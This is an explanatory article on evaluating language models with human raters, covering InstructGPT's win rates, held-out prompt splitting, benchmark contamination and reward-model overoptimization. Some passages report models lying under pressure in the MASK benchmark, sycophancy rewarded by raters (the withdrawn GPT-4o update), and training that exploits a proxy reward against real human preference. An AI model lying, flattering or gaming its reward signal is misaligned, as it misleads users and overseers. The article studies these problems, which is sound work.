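# Evaluating the helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness of language models with human raters on held-out prompts

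## What a human preference evaluation is

A human preference evaluation is a test of language models in which people compare the models' answers and say which they prefer. A language model is a program that generates text in response to a prompt, which is the text a user or tester gives it. Typically, two or more models answer the same prompt, and a person called a rater ranks the answers. Testers repeat this over hundreds or thousands of prompts and calculate a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred its answer to that of a fixed baseline model. They use held-out prompts, which were not part of the model's training, because a model could otherwise score well by having learned the test prompts. In the same session, raters often also judge whether an answer is true and whether it could do harm.

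### Why an answer key is not enough

A computer can mark a multiple-choice question because it has a right answer, but much of what people ask of a language model, such as writing a cover letter, has no single right answer. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for writing personalized content, explains that many different outputs may be equally valid. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had contractors sort the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. Public test sets are weighted more toward tasks that a computer can mark.

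One way around the problem is to write a reference answer and score the model's answer by how closely it resembles the reference. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two long-established measures, count shared words and phrases, while BERTScore uses a neural network to compare meanings. *Lexara-RF* (2026) compared all three with human judgment for assistants that answer questions about data in conversation, and found correlations of 0.18, 0.24 and 0.46, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The task was narrow, and more elaborate automatic scores, including some that also used a reference, did substantially better on it. The low correlations are therefore partly due to the crude ways these three measures compare answers.

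The reference can also be worse than the model's output, and the model can then lose marks for departing from it. For *References Matter* (2025), three master's students in computational linguistics scored summaries of 48 documents on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Each document had five summaries by people and four by language models, shuffled and anonymized. The students typically scored the models' summaries higher than the human ones, which were supposed to serve as the references.

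People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write down the rule they used, so human preference evaluations ask them directly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to be most valuable for intuitions like these, which are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate".

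### The same judgment in training and in testing

Developers collect this kind of judgment to train models as well as to test them. They do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues applied in three steps. First, people wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers trained a language model to imitate those answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the developers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the developers adjusted the language model so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model. People who write or rank answers for training are called labelers, though the same person may also work as a rater.

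The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point higher. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. The developers also penalized the language model for drifting too far from its imitation-trained starting point. Without a constraint like this, training can keep raising the reward score after the answers stop improving, a failure known as overoptimization.

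Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, made training and testing overlap almost completely. Their workers chatted with an assistant that offered two responses at every turn, and chose the more helpful one. These choices trained the reward model. When the two responses came from different models, the choices also gave a win rate between those models, and this comparison data went into the training set too. Using the same choices for both purposes saves labeling work, but if people regularly overlook some kind of error when they label, they will probably overlook it again when they rate, and the test will not reveal it.

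### Helpful, honest and harmless

Raters need some criteria for picking the better answer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and many later evaluations start from these criteria.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* describes an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant clearly attempts the task, is concise, and asks for missing details. It also redirects ill-informed requests, for example by suggesting another approach to someone who wants to build a website in assembly language. An honest assistant gives accurate information and is calibrated, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It must also be honest about its own abilities and knowledge, and imitating a modest expert is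 not enough. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice.

Askell and colleagues called the criteria subtle, ambiguous and at least somewhat subjective. Honesty is the most objective of them, while what counts as harmful varies between people and cultures. The criteria can also conflict, as when an honest remark hurts the feelings of the person who asked for it. Askell and colleagues consider that conflict superficial, because all three criteria can be combined into the single idea of acting in that person's interest. Conflicts between people are harder to resolve. For example, an assistant cannot help one user build a bomb without harming the people the user means to attack.

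When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model mainly on judgments of helpfulness and tested it on judgments of harmlessness, or the reverse, it did much worse than chance. An overall preference therefore involves a trade-off between the two. Bai and colleagues mostly left that trade-off to their workers' intuitions, while Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions.

### Why testers measure truthfulness in place of honesty

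Ouyang and colleagues adopted the three criteria but replaced honesty with truthfulness for the purpose of measurement. Honesty is whether a model says what it believes, while truthfulness is whether its statements are true. A model that repeats a popular myth it absorbed from its training text is untruthful but not dishonest. Testing for honesty would require comparing the answer with the model's belief, and Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to infer the beliefs of what they called "a big black box". A rater sees only the answer, but can at least check whether it is true.

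Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness in two ways. Raters looked for closed-domain hallucinations, meaning information in the output that is absent from the source text, such as a detail in a summary that isn't in the article. The models also answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. The researchers conceded that these measures capture only a small part of what truthfulness means.

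Researchers have since found a workable test of honesty. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked each model about a fact several times in neutral terms and used a consistent answer as a stand-in for its belief. They then set the model a task that gave it a reason to state something false, such as writing a press statement, and counted a lie if the statement contradicted the neutral answer. Another language model extracted the claims from the answers. When people checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

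Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Ren and colleagues listed lying rates for ten models, which ranged from 27% to 63% of examples. Those models are now old, and at least some newer ones do much better on the benchmark. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a MASK honesty rate of 95.4% for that model.

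MASK covers only outright lies. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defines honesty more broadly, to also include admitting the limits of one's knowledge. A model that guesses with great confidence and happens to be right is accurate but not honest in this sense, so a test that counts only correct answers does not measure this kind of honesty.

### The InstructGPT evaluation, step by step

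InstructGPT is the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues produced by applying RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The models come in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The evaluation compared them with plain GPT-3, models that had received only the supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which places some worked examples before the user's request to show what an answer looks like. To make the comparison with few-shot GPT-3 fair, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best set of examples.

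The developers tested the models on 3,196 prompts from customers whose prompts they had kept out of training. Half the prompts were 49 tokens (words or pieces of words) or shorter. The competing models answered each prompt, and a rater evaluated their answers. The raters came from the team of about 40 contractors who had also labeled the training data. The rater had not written the prompt, so they had to work out what its author wanted.

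The rater first scored each answer on its own for overall quality, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and then marked eleven yes/no flags. Four concerned the quality of the work: whether the answer failed to follow the instruction, satisfied an explicit constraint such as a word limit, contained a hallucination, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Five concerned harm: whether the answer contained sexual content, contained violent content, encouraged or failed to discourage violence or self-harm, denigrated a protected group, or gave harmful advice. The last two recorded whether the answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. After rating the answers individually, the rater ranked them all from best to worst and was encouraged to declare ties between answers of similar quality.

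Raters had written instructions for most trade-offs among helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In most cases they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. The exception was an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, the instructions suggested that raters ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. During training, labelers had put helpfulness first, so the models were tested against a somewhat different standard from the one they had learned.

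Ouyang and colleagues used the rankings to compute how often each model's answer beat that of the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. They chose this baseline because it performed near the middle of the models compared. A win rate of 50% means that a model did as well as the baseline, but it doesn't show whether either model is good.

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4%, so a well-chosen prompt alone recovered part of the advantage. Raters even preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. InstructGPT also did better than GPT-3 on all four flags that measured the quality of the work. The other flags came up too rarely to show a difference between the models.

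GPT-3 was a weak baseline by later standards. It had learned to continue text, and often did so when a user wanted it to carry out a request. In one example that Ouyang and colleagues selected, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Much of the 85% probably reflects GPT-3's tendency to continue requests instead of carrying them out.

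Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks with answer keys, to see whether these could replace data from their customers and labelers. They were a poor substitute. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78 ± 4% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79 ± 4%.

### Three questions behind a win rate

A win rate is specific to the prompts and raters used to measure it, and it reflects only what those raters could notice.

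The InstructGPT prompts may not represent real use. They came from customers trying out models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experiments, and none came from finished products. For most of the project, OpenAI chose its customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the group toward the company's own networks. About 96% of the prompts were in English. The prompts also suited InstructGPT because people had written them for earlier versions of it, but the results did not change significantly when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts written for GPT-3.

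The raters' preferences may not represent other people's. Most of the contractors were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers. A second group, who had labeled none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same hiring companies. Neither group had submitted the prompts, so the raters could have misjudged what a customer wanted even when they all agreed.

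Raters can miss errors in what they are shown. Bai and colleagues did not expect their workers to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred responses with broken web links, which a single click would have revealed. Harder material requires more expensive raters. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare work in their own occupations, such as reports and spreadsheets, without labels showing whether a person or a model had made it. Style may still have identified some models, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Although the professionals spent over an hour on each comparison on average, they agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

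## Choosing test prompts and keeping them out of training

To build a set of held-out prompts, testers collect prompts, remove duplicates, limit how many come from any one user, assign each user to either training or testing, and draw a sample. A mistake at one of these steps can make the test prompts unrepresentative or let close copies of them into the training data.

### From customer requests to a test set

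The first InstructGPT model had no users to supply prompts, so Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to write them. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, some included worked examples, and some were based on uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI then put a model trained on this material in its Playground, where customers saw an alert that their prompts could be used for training.

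Customers often reuse a template and change only one part of it. The researchers therefore treated prompts that shared a long opening as duplicates. This check takes little compute, but it misses templates whose changing part comes first. Another method, MinHash, estimates how many short word sequences two texts share, wherever they occur. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) applied it to WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Removing duplicates was important there because a few users had contributed many similar prompts.

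Ouyang and colleagues also kept at most 200 prompts per user ID, so that no busy customer could dominate the data. The final test set averaged far fewer, at 1.81 prompts per customer. Its 3,196 prompts therefore came from about 1,770 customers.

They then split the prompts by user ID, so that everything a customer wrote went to the same side. Suppose a shop owner submits 100 requests that differ only in the product, such as "Blue ceramic mug, 350 ml. Write a cheerful description for my web shop in under 50 words." The duplicate check keeps all 100 because their openings differ, and the cap allows them too. If testers assign 80% of all prompts to training at random, about 80 of the shop's requests go to training and about 20 to the test set. The model learns from labelers' rankings what they like in answer to this particular request, and raters then judge it on 20 more of the same, even though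 no test prompt appears word for word in training.

Even a few near-identical prompts from one user cause the same problem. If a user submits two and one is in the test set, a random split puts the other in training 80% of the time. With five, at least one of the other four ends up in training more than 99% of the time. Splitting by user prevents this by keeping all of a user's prompts together.

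Splitting prompts by user can still leave leaks between training and test data. Two colleagues with separate accounts may share a template, which a split by organization would catch. The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes a split by user ID, but the appendix describes one by organization. Strangers may also copy the same prompt from a web page, so testers need to look for duplicates across users as well as within each user's prompts. *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (2022) found 228 dialogues in the test portion of DailyDialog, a published dataset of everyday conversations, that were identical or nearly identical to dialogues in its training portion.

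The final sample can still differ from the training prompts. InstructGPT's test prompts averaged 115 tokens, compared with 199 for the prompts used to train the reward model. About 12% of them were closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a supplied text, compared with 19% in reward-model training. Raters can check for closed-domain hallucinations only on these prompts, so that measurement uses a small part of the test set. The researchers also told contractors to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, although a real assistant has to respond to those too.

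### Training, validation and test prompts

Developers usually divide their prompts into three sets. They use the training prompts to adjust the model's parameters, and the validation prompts to choose between versions of the model, for example to decide when to stop training. Once those decisions are final, they use the test prompts to evaluate the chosen version.

In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues used validation prompts to make several choices before the test. After one pass through the training data, the supervised model got worse at predicting labelers' answers to validation prompts. With more passes, however, its answers earned higher reward-model scores and people liked them better. The researchers trained for 16 passes and picked the final supervised model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. They used the same method to choose GPT-3's few-shot prompt from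 four candidates and to choose among the versions of GPT-3 they had fine-tuned on FLAN and T0.

When developers choose the version of a model with the highest validation score, that score tends to overstate how good the version is. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and chance moves each one's score up or down with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring version will on average appear about 1.5 points better than it is. Testing it on new prompts removes this bias, but does not correct errors in the reward model, which can favor the same kind of bad answer on every set of prompts.

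A test set becomes a validation set once developers start changing the model in response to its results. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models from the Allen Institute for AI, therefore used one group of evaluations to guide development and kept another unseen until the end. It dropped any training dataset that contained more than 2% of the items in an unseen evaluation. But for the development evaluations, it sometimes removed only the matching prompts, because losing the whole dataset would have hurt the model.

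### How the source of the prompts affects the result

The customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model data divided by use as follows:

| Use | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, emails, advertisements) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Closed question answering (from a supplied text) | 2.6% |
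| Extraction | 1.9% |

On a test set with this mix, the overall win rate depends mostly on how well the model handles writing prompts. If its win rate on closed question answering fell from 50% to zero, its overall win rate would drop by only 1.3 percentage points. A company that wants a model to answer questions about its own documents would learn little from the overall win rate.

The mix of prompts partly explains why the FLAN and T0 models did poorly, though each was trained on about a million examples. Ouyang and colleagues attributed the результат to public datasets, which favor tasks that a computer can mark and have less varied prompts than real users write. On some of these datasets, however, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, RLHF made the model worse than the original GPT-3, and the researchers had to modify the training to reduce the decline.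 With different test prompts, GPT-3 could have come out ahead.

Prompts also depend on which model people were writing for. A typical InstructGPT prompt is an instruction, such as a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. A GPT-3 user was more likely to start a numbered list of baby names and leave the model to continue it. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-3 users' prompts, raters still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. Because these prompts favored GPT-3, the result is better evidence for InstructGPT than a larger sample of InstructGPT prompts would have been.

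Training on requests that resemble the test prompts can raise a model's score. In one *Tulu 3* experiment, leaving WildChat's real user conversations out of supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval from 12.4% to 7.5%, while its average over all evaluations fell only from 60.1 to 58.9. AlpacaEval is a published set of open-ended prompts on which a model judge compares answers with those of a fixed baseline. The paper does not list WildChat among the datasets that overlapped significantly with AlpacaEval, so the benefit probably came from similar requests, not copies.

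### Private, published and live prompts

Testers can keep a fixed set of prompts private, publish it, or collect new prompts from users as the test runs. Each choice has a different weakness:

| Prompts | Leakage into training | Repeatability | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed private set | Low at first, but possible | High for the owner; outsiders cannot check the result | Depends on the source, and declines as habits change |
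| Published set | High, and grows with time | High for everyone | Depends on the source, and declines as habits change |
| Live user prompts | Low for new requests | Low, because the prompts keep changing | High for the people who use that service |

Live prompts are not always new, since visitors to public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena often submit the same ones. A test can also move from one row of the table to another. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a preference test for reward models, took about 70% of its prompts from previously unreleased WildChat conversations and checked that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. The prompts were fresh at first, but publication exposed them to the same risks as any other published set.

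Private prompts can leak during testing, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the prompts to its developer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that questions people enter into models can become candidate training data for future models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that restricted test sets may also enter training data indirectly, for instance through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.

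Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping a test set private blocks only one of five routes to contamination, exposure to the test item itself. The model may still have read the documents the item's author worked from, read about later events that revealed the answer, or practiced so many items of the same pattern that it no longer needs the skill under test. It may also find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. Two coders applied this scheme to 41 model releases and evaluation papers and found none that addressed all five routes. They often disagreed about which routes were relevant to a document, so the audit's more detailed figures are uncertain.

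Of the ways training can raise a model's score on open-ended prompts, practice on similar tasks is the hardest to judge. Keeping a set of cover letter requests secret doesn't stop a model from benefiting from training on thousands of other cover letters. That training is legitimate preparation if the testers want to predict how well the model will write cover letters for its users, but it makes the score too high as a measure of how well the model follows unfamiliar instructions.

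### How published prompts enter training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, including test sets posted there. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other sources of contamination: blog posts and teaching materials that discuss test items, fine-tuning datasets that include similar questions, and developers who deliberately add test items to raise their models' scores.

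Training on chat logs is a particular risk for preference evaluations, because people try out published test prompts on chatbots. *Tulu 3* found 46.5% of AlpacaEval's prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, 19.2% in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users shared online, and 18.3% in OpenAssistant 2, which volunteers wrote. The test prompts may have leaked into these collections, but the makers of the test set may also have taken prompts from the same collections, or both may have copied popular prompts from elsewhere. In each case, a model trained on one of these collections has been trained on the test prompts it contains.

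*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) treats leaking a question alone as less serious than leaking it with its answer. That makes sense for multiple-choice tests, but a leaked prompt can matter more in preference training. RLHF trains on the model's own answers, so if a test prompt is among the training prompts, training directly improves the model's answer to it, even though no answer leaked.

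### What duplicate filters miss

The usual defense is to search the training data for test prompts and remove any matches. *Tulu 3* counted a test prompt as overlapping if more than half its tokens lay in eight-token sequences that also occurred in a single training prompt. This method catches exact copies and math problems in which only a few numbers differ, but it misses more heavily edited copies. For example, changing every eighth token would remove every match. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later open model from the same institute, still matched sequences of words. It concentrated on a late stage of training because earlier work suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

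This kind of matching fails completely on translated text. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that translated test items in training data could also evade ordinary embedding searches, which compare texts by numerical representations of their meaning, and still raise scores substantially. *Tulu 3* reports difficulty using embeddings to distinguish a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject.

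*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) addresses that difficulty with a model judge. Word matching and embeddings first select suspicious pairs of texts, and the judge then assesses whether training on one would give an unfair advantage on the other. The material it caught included chat prompts from benchmarks that had reappeared in RLHF prompt collections in other languages, including Chinese, Polish and German. Some had different numbers, such as a puzzle about traveling a short distance that gave 50 meters instead of the original 500. NVIDIA's developers removed these prompts before training.

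They tested the method by altering every question in two benchmarks in 13 ways, including paraphrase, translation and deleting words. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of long command-line tasks, word matching alone found 26% of the altered copies, embeddings found 61% and the judge found 88%. None of the three wrongly flagged any of 731 questions from a similar benchmark. With all three combined, the method found 95% of the translations on Terminal-Bench but only 79% on GPQA Diamond, whose short science questions contain less distinctive text. Chat prompts are often short too, so the detection rate for them is probably closer to 79%.

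The judge checks only the pairs that the two earlier methods select, so a copy that both miss stays in the training data. The judge is also instructed to ignore prompts that share only a topic or format. That distinction is fairly clear for math problems but much less clear for two requests for an apology to a landlord, where the topic is most of the task.

### Checking a finished model

Outsiders usually cannot search a developer's training data, so they have to look for signs of contamination in the model's behavior, such as reciting test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, five solved examples and a test question, and let them continue writing after their answer. Some wrote out other questions from the same test set word for word, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA,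 a set of science questions, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It had the highest average score of the four models over 20 benchmarks, 85.2, but fell to last place with 68.6 without credit for the items it had recited. These benchmarks have answer keys, but testers could look for recited preference prompts in the same way. A model that recites none of the prompts may still have trained on them.

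Other methods measure the probability the model assigns to the test text, on the theory that text seen in training should be easier to predict. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that these methods perform close to chance when the comparison texts are properly matched. Without matching, they can appear to work because they detect some other difference between the texts, such as age.

Testers can also change the test items and see whether the score falls. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on text containing zero to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to ten copies and approached the maximum at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gain disappeared, so the models had memorized the solutions without learning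 the mathematics. The gain was also smaller on problems with longer solutions and when the models chose words more randomly.

Memorized text may therefore help less in a preference evaluation, where answers are often long and involve some randomness, than in a multiple-choice test. But the largest of these models had only 344 million parameters, and larger models may be better at applying what they memorized to reworded prompts. Angulo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on reworded test items reached the level of GPT-4. RLHF could also teach a model which responses people like for a particular prompt without the model memorizing any text, and the MATH experiment did not test that.

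A falling score is hard to interpret if the altered items are also harder. *Excess Separability* proposes avoiding this problem by withholding a randomly chosen part of the test set when the rest is published, which testers must plan in advance. Because the split is random, the two parts should be equally difficult. In a preference evaluation, testers could compare a model's win rates on the published and withheld prompts, both measured against a baseline model that predates publication. A clear gap would suggest that the published prompts, or close copies, had influenced training. Testers would need to keep near-identical prompts in the same part and count each group as a single item. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) warns that treating such prompts as independent overstates an audit's power to detect contamination.

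## Why held-out prompts matter: overfitting to labelers

Held-out prompts stop a model from scoring well through practice on the test itself. They do not stop it from learning what its labelers like, because those tastes apply to new prompts too. A measured win rate mixes four components:

| Component | Example | Do held-out prompts remove it? | Do held-out raters remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | The answer solves the user's problem | No | No |
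| Shared errors of taste | Nearly all raters reward a confident tone, even in wrong answers | No | No |
| Labeler quirks | One team of labelers is unusually fond of bullet points | No | Yes |
| Prompt fit | Training improved the model's answer to this particular prompt | Yes | No |

Suppose a team of labelers likes bullet points more than most people do. The reward model learns to score bullet points highly, and RLHF then makes the language model use them everywhere, including on prompts outside its training data. If the same labelers rate the answers to held-out prompts, they will favor the bullet points again, while raters with other tastes will not.

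A tester can estimate the effects of prompt fit and labeler quirks by subtraction. In an invented example, a model wins 70% of comparisons when its own labelers judge its answers to training prompts. It wins 67% with the same labelers and held-out prompts, so prompt fit accounts for about three points. It wins 63% when the raters are held out too, so labeler quirks account for about four more. The remaining 13 points above an even 50% combine real quality with mistaken preferences that both groups of raters share, and adding more prompts or raters of the same kind cannot separate the two. These estimates are approximate because the components can interact. For example, labelers may like bullet points only in answers to certain kinds of prompt.

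### Held-out labelers in the InstructGPT evaluation

Ouyang and colleagues tested in two ways whether InstructGPT had learned the quirks of its training labelers. The first was the test described earlier, with raters who had labeled none of the training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did, so quirks cannot explain most of InstructGPT's advantage.

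The contractors' quirks could still explain some of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. InstructGPT won 85% of direct comparisons, so quirks could have added several points without changing which model won. Between two models of similar quality, several points could decide the result. The effect also depends on the baseline. Most comparisons used a supervised model that had learned from answers the same contractors wrote. It may have picked up some of their tastes, which would then partly cancel out. GPT-3 had learned nothing from the contractors, so their tastes would not cancel out in comparisons with it.

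For the second test, the researchers divided their training labelers into five groups. They trained a reward model on the rankings of four groups, used it to predict the preferences of the fifth, and repeated this with each group left out in turn. The reward models predicted the preferences of the left-out labelers with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labelers whose rankings were used in training.

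The gap is 2.8 percentage points, plus or minus about one point if the two errors are independent. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the reward models were 22.4 points better than chance on seen labelers and 19.6 points better on unseen ones. About an eighth of their improvement over chance was therefore specific to the labelers they were trained on. If any of the comparisons from seen labelers had also been in the training data, part of that eighth would come from fitting the prompts rather than the labelers. *LoRe* (2025), which describes a way to adapt reward models to individual users, avoids this ambiguity by measuring accuracy for seen users on new pairs of responses and reporting accuracy for unseen users separately.

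A small gap in accuracy can still lead to a large gap in win rate. The cross-validation tested reward models on a fixed set of answers, whereas RLHF trains the language model to produce whatever answers score highest. A slight bonus for bullet points might change only a few percent of a reward model's predictions but still put bullet points in almost every answer after training.

### How different the held-out raters were

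Both groups of InstructGPT contractors came through the same vendors, the freelancing platform Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. Only the training labelers took the screening test, which selected for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. This difference makes the two groups' agreement slightly stronger evidence than agreement between identically chosen groups would be. But a taste common to contract workers in this market would appear in both groups, and the comparison could not distinguish it from quality. Raters from elsewhere, such as the customers who wrote the prompts, might not share that taste.

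Whether an error counts as a quirk or a shared error therefore depends on how far outside the original team testers recruit raters. Ouyang and colleagues called their experiment preliminary and described InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and not to human values in general.

Pooling many labelers' judgments dilutes their individual quirks but does not produce a neutral standard. *PEBS* (2026), which describes a method for calibrating reward models to individual raters, points out that a pooled reward model fits an average rater who matches no actual person. A second team of labelers with different average preferences could rate the resulting language model lower.

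Errors that nearly all raters share are harder to find because raters do not disagree about them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report that labelers in an earlier project gave high ratings to summaries that researchers considered fairly poor. Held-out labelers from the same pool would probably have approved of those summaries too. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving their labelers detailed instructions, answering their questions in a chat room and checking how often the labelers agreed with the researchers. This brings labelers closer to the researchers' standard, but it does not correct mistakes that the researchers also make.

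Once testers suspect a shared taste, they can estimate its effect. Stiennon and colleagues' models wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones they were compared with. Adjusting for length lowered the models' win rate by about five points, to roughly 65% for the larger model. Some of those five points may reflect better quality, since a longer summary can cover more. Other shared tastes are harder to measure than length. A liking for flattery contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, and training can make wrong answers more convincing to the people who judge them.

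### Two reward models from one dataset

Bai and colleagues looked for overfitting by splitting their comparison data, rather than their workers, in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a language model to earn high scores from one reward model and used the other to score it during training. They repeated this with models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

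The two scores stayed close for roughly the first 150,000 reinforcement learning samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher average scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust to this overfitting. When the researchers trained small language models against equally small reward models, the language models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

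The divergence comes from peculiarities of one half of the data, such as which comparisons it included and where workers chose carelessly. Because Bai and colleagues did not split the data by worker, many workers probably contributed to both halves. Both reward models would then have learned those workers' quirks, raising both scores without creating a gap between them. Splitting by worker would have tested for these quirks, but not for errors that all the workers shared.

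Bai and colleagues warned that the two reward models could fail in the same way. Another of their tests suggests how. On comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers, a 52-billion-parameter reward model was confidently wrong three times, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the polished answer gave the total number of US presidential electors as 270 instead of 538. A second reward model trained on the same workers' judgments would probably make the same mistake, so the gap between the two scores understates the overfitting.

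Having people compare versions of the language model from different points in its training is a more rigorous test, but it costs more and takes longer. When Bai and colleagues did this, the workers' ratings improved substantially during training but did not match the ratings predicted from the reward model's scores.

### When people stop agreeing with the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues took this kind of test further, deliberately training too hard. Their training maximized the reward model's score minus a penalty:

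r − λ log(p / p₀)

Here r is the score of a summary, p is the probability that the trained model writes that summary, and p₀ is the probability that the starting model does. A large λ keeps the trained model close to the starting model. The researchers trained a series of models with different penalties and asked labelers to compare each model's summaries with the human-written ones. They measured how far each model had moved from the starting model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p / p₀) over the trained model's outputs. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically.

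With light optimization, people liked the summaries more. With further optimization, their preference peaked and then fell, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The most heavily trained model in this experiment had a KL divergence of about 250, while the models Stiennon and colleagues used for their main results had KL divergences of 14 and 18.

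Held-out prompts reveal this failure only if people rate the answers, because the reward model makes the same errors on new prompts. Human raters will give lower scores once the answers get noticeably worse.

### The fitted formulas

Human judgments are too expensive to collect in the numbers needed to trace this rise and fall precisely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, came from the InstructGPT project and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of those labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized answers against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

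They optimized in two ways: by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in average gold score over the starting model. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it, among other things. Broadly, α reflects how quickly optimization improves the answers, and β reflects how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

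Taking α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values and not fitted ones, the best-of-n formula gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
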